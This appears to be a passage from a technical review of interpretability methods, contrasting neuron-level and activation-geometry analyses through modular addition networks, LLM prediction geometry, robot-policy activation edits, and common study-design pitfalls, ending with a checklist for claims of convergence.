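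A small example shows that the distances between activations and the behavior of later neurons can change independently. Suppose coordinate x has a variance of 100 and no later layer uses it. Coordinate y is −1 or 1 equally often, and a later neuron computes ReLU(y). If a new condition doubles the spread of x, the mean squared distance between inputs rises from 202 to 802, but the output stays the same. If the condition instead adds 2 to every y, the distances stay the same, but the neuron goes from being active on half the inputs to being active on all of them, so a small change to y affects the output twice as often.

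When neuron activity and geometry both differ between conditions, neither result independently confirms the other, because both come from the same activations and can share a confound. If injected prompts are longer, for example, neurons that respond to length will behave differently and the activation cloud will change too. Patching the neurons and remeasuring the cloud is a better test of whether the two differences are connected. If the difference in shape shrinks, and patching equally active random neurons doesn't shrink it, the selected neurons help to produce it. They could still affect the output by a route that doesn't depend on the change in shape.

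When neither the neurons nor the geometry show a difference, the analyst needs to know how small a difference each method can detect. For example, the analyst could take two groups of English prompts, mix a growing share of French prompts into one of them, and record the smallest share that each method detects.

### Modular addition: the clock and the pizza

The best-studied case of similar geometry and disputed mechanism is modular addition, in which a sum wraps around at a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks that learn this task often place the numbers on a circle, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a "robust empirical regularity". But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and no more than 12% of deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

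On a circle, the number a has the coordinates

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

where the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. Nanda and colleagues had earlier described networks that add the two angles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for GPT-J. This method, now known as the clock algorithm, requires multiplying the cosines and sines of the two angles. Attention can multiply, since it computes weights from the tokens and applies them to the tokens' vectors. Each possible answer c then gets the score

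clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

Zhong and colleagues trained a network whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value, so that it could only add the two vectors before the MLP. It found another solution, which they named the pizza algorithm. The network takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle, and the MLP then doubles the midpoint's angle. The score is

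pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The table compares the two for four sums whose answer on a 12-hour clock is 4. Each hour is 30 degrees.

| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Pizza score for 4 | Clock score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 30°, 90° | 60° | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0 + 4 | 0°, 120° | 60° | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 + 10 | 180°, 300° | 240° | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 + 11 | 150°, 330° | none | 0 | 1 |

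Doubling either 60 or 240 degrees gives 120 degrees, the position of 4. All midpoints for the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza. ReLU neurons can do the doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. The method fails for 5 + 11 because their midpoint is the centre. Networks get around this with several circles of different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

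Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions with p = 59. The score of the correct answer depended on a − b in the network with fixed attention, as the pizza formula predicts, but not in a standard network. When they kept only one circle in the embeddings of the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so the gradients of each score with respect to the two input vectors should match. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with standard attention. As the researchers gradually strengthened the attention, the networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method.

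### A shared geometry

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that this difference had been overstated. They modelled each first-layer neuron's input as a sum of two waves, one in a and one in b. In their account, each neuron is active for a set of related answers, and neurons with different frequencies together single out the correct one. Remainders can identify a number in a similar way. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The researchers treated the clock and the pizza as different low-level versions of this scheme.

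Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the low-level representations are the same too. They grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group's inputs as a cloud, with one point for every pair (a, b). If each neuron shifts its two waves by the same amount φ, its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

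The two expressions in brackets are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, multiplied by 2. The neurons' inputs depend only on these two numbers, however many neurons the group contains, so the cloud is a flat disc. If the two shifts are unrelated, the inputs depend on four numbers and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the circle that the clock algorithm requires.

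They then examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. Both had the disc, with over 99% of the variance in two principal directions. A network that received the two embeddings side by side had the torus. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts matched almost as closely with learned attention as with fixed attention. Persistent homology also gave nearly the same results for both kinds of attention, mostly discs in the first layer and discs or circles later. But even on data this clean, the method can miss small holes. In every case the researchers checked by hand, an apparent disc in the output scores was a ring whose hole was too small for the method to find.

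This doesn't settle the dispute, because the gradient test still separated networks with learned attention from those with fixed attention in the researchers' own data. The distance between the distributions of the test's results, where zero means identical, was 0.78 for these two kinds of network. That is not far below the 0.97 between learned attention and a network that simply adds the embeddings. The researchers point out that the gradient test can't classify every individual network. But networks with similar clouds can still respond differently to small changes in their inputs, because learned attention weights also change with a and b.

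The disc also leaves out a little of the variance. In networks with learned attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few neurons whose input also contains a wave in a + b, which is what the clock algorithm computes. A component with less than 1% of the variance could still affect the answer. One could test this by removing the component from a trained clock network and measuring accuracy, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared activations and gradients without removing anything.

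Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by listing the MLP's outputs for every input, without explaining how its neurons produce them. Two networks whose activations have the same shape can have MLPs with different input-output formulas, and even MLPs with the same formula can differ in their neurons.

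### Distance without a change in prediction

A cloud can also change shape without changing the output, because distance combines length and direction. For two vectors X and Y at an angle θ,

|X − Y|² = |X|² + |Y|² − 2|X||Y| cos θ

Two final-layer vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths of 10 and 30, are 20 apart. RMSNorm makes them identical, so they give the same prediction. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are only 10 apart but can give different predictions.

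Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, studied tokens from Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared the angle and the straight-line distance between each pair of token vectors with the difference between the model's next-token predictions. In roughly the last third of the layers, tokens whose vectors were separated by smaller angles had more similar predictions. Straight-line distance had no stable relationship with prediction similarity at any depth.

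That result comes from comparing vectors from different tokens. When every vector came from a full stop at the end of a passage, straight-line distance also tracked the predictions, more closely in later layers. Mixing different final tokens can therefore add distances that have little to do with what the model predicts.

To test causation, Haim and McNamee used 144 questions about which month comes a given number of months after another. They turned the last token's vector towards the average direction for a different answer, without changing its length. In the late layers, this shifted the model's preference towards that answer. Changing only the length to match the average for that answer had no such effect at any layer.

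They conclude that length carries information about the context but doesn't determine the prediction. The architecture guarantees some of this, because the final normalisation cancels the length of the last residual vector. In earlier layers, length could still matter, since the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. The experiment may not have tested this strongly, because matching the lengths of the average vectors for different months changes little if those lengths are already similar.

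These results suggest scaling every last-token vector to unit length and then remeasuring the wider spacing that Fay and colleagues found for injected prompts. If the difference disappears, it came from length and may have little effect on the output. If it remains, the next step is to rotate the vectors and see whether the predictions change.

### Variance and causal role

Directions with high variance dominate distances and the participation ratio, but they needn't matter most for the output. To a first approximation, a principal direction v with variance λ contributes

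λ(g · v)²

to the variance of a score, where g is the score's gradient. A direction with a variance of 100 and a gradient of 0.01 contributes 0.01. One with a variance of 0.25 and a gradient of 2 contributes 1, which is a hundred times as much. An analyst who ranks directions by this product instead of by λ can see which parts of the cloud are likely to affect the score, and then test them by intervention.

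*AVL-JEPA* (2026) removed the highest-variance directions from two world models, which predict the consequences of actions. It then measured regret, or how much worse the chosen action was than the best one available. In the baseline model, removing up to five directions changed regret by only about 0.01. Removing 20 lowered it by 0.042, so the model chose better actions without them. The paper concludes that these directions mostly held irrelevant information. The paper's proposed model, which was trained to link its predictions more closely to actions, relied on its highest-variance directions to rank actions. These results come from one simple environment, not from language models, but they show that variance alone doesn't show whether a direction is useful.

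### Editing the geometry of a robot policy

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) combines several tests of this kind in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its main subject is MolmoBot, in which a vision-language model processes the images and text, and an action expert reads from that model, receives the robot's joint angles and plans the movements.

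The researchers trained one linear probe to predict the distance to objects closer than 15 cm and another for objects 15 to 70 cm away. They erased the direction used by the far probe, trained a new far probe on what remained, and repeated this 32 times. The R² for far distances fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while for near distances it stayed at 0.71. Erasing the near directions had the opposite effect. The model therefore represents near and far distances in largely separate directions. But the researchers measured only how well the probes predicted distance, not what the robot did, so the experiment doesn't show which directions the model uses to grasp an object.

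When they rotated the wrist in simulation, the action expert's activations traced an open arc instead of a circle, because the joint can't complete a full turn. To test the effect on behaviour, they then edited the angle represented in the activations. For each degree added, the planned movement turned the wrist about a third of a degree in the opposite direction. When they held the edit throughout the movement, the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle.

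The arc probably represents where the wrist is, not where it should go. If the model has the wrong estimate of the current angle, it plans a movement to correct the apparent error. An analyst who expected the wrist to follow the edit might conclude that the arc was the wrong representation. The expected direction of an effect depends on whether the activations represent the current state or a command.

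For the gripper, the researchers worked back from the output, using gradients to find changes to the activations that would flip the open or close command while keeping the arm still. In a late layer of the action expert, these changes pointed from the cluster of open states to the cluster of closed states, or the reverse. In an earlier layer, similar changes also flipped the command but didn't point from one cluster to the other. The direction that separates two clusters is therefore not always the one that changes the output. The researchers read these effects from the planned actions, which they did not execute on the robot.

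Another experiment made the scene appear frozen by showing the model the same camera frame twice. A classifier predicted the task phase from the model's activations. While the robot was reaching for an object, the repeated frame shifted the predictions towards "grasp", and commands to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. While the robot was placing an object, the classifier usually still predicted "place", but commands to close the gripper fell by 68 points. The phase labels were too coarse to capture that change in behaviour.

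### Study designs that mislead

A design error can make the two levels appear to agree when they share a confound, or to disagree when they measure different things.

**Prompt length and variety.** Averages over all the tokens in a prompt vary less for longer prompts. If tokens were independent and had equal variance, the averages for 15-token prompts would lie 1.7 times closer together than those for 5-token prompts, whatever the model did with them. Greater variety can move prompts farther apart, as it may have done for the injected prompts of Fay and colleagues. Haim and McNamee separated short passages from long ones and also shuffled the words of each passage. Shuffling keeps the same words, so any difference from the original comes from their order.

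**Choice of token.** If some prompts in a group end in a full stop and others in a question mark, their last-token vectors may form two clusters. A neuron that detects question marks will also respond differently to the two kinds of prompt, so the two analyses would agree because of punctuation. Ending every prompt with the same token avoids this, except in the earliest layers. Vectors should also be read the same way in every group. Pandey and colleagues averaged over tokens for most prompts but used a single token for single-word concepts, so some differences between their groups could come from the averaging.

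Neuron-level and geometric analyses can disagree because they use different prompts. A barcode describes thousands of prompts, while a patching experiment may use a few selected pairs. If a condition strongly affects 5% of prompts, a large cloud will contain many of them, but 20 randomly chosen prompts have a 36% chance of containing none. The patching experiment could then miss a real effect. Running both analyses on the same prompts removes this mismatch and lets researchers check whether the prompts with the largest neuron effects are the ones that moved within the cloud.

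If an analyst tests 32 layers at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%. Dividing the threshold by 32 keeps this chance below 5%. Pandey and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They describe it as covering comparisons between groups of prompts, so a search over layers needs its own correction. Neighbouring layers also share most of their residual stream, so finding the same effect in several of them isn't independent replication.

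A permutation test can deal with both problems. The analyst shuffles the condition labels across prompts, repeats the analysis at every layer and records the largest difference. After many repetitions, the real maximum should exceed at least 95% of the shuffled maxima.

Matching peaks are also weak evidence. In a 32-layer network, the peaks from two unrelated analyses would fall within three layers of each other about 21% of the time if each peak were equally likely to occur at any layer. The chance is higher if both methods tend to peak in the middle of the network.

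### Checklist for claims of convergence

A paper that claims its neuron and cloud analyses converge should have good answers to these questions:

1. **Did both analyses use the same data?** They should use the same model, prompts, layers and token positions, and the paper should define "neuron".
2. **What result would have counted as disagreement?** In the study by Fay and colleagues, the local and global loop measures move in opposite directions in some late layers, yet the paper treats both as support for one conclusion.
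3. **Does a simpler explanation account for both results?** The authors should check vector length, dominant coordinates, and prompt length and variety.
4. **Is some of the agreement built in?** The vision-language-action study found similar geometry in different models, but it notes that fitting every model to the same labels guarantees part of the similarity.
5. **Did the authors choose the layers and neurons on separate data?** If not, the reported agreement may come from selecting the best match.
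6. **Did an intervention connect the two levels?** Changing the neurons should change the cloud as predicted, and changing the relevant part of the cloud should change the output. Random changes of the same size should have less effect.
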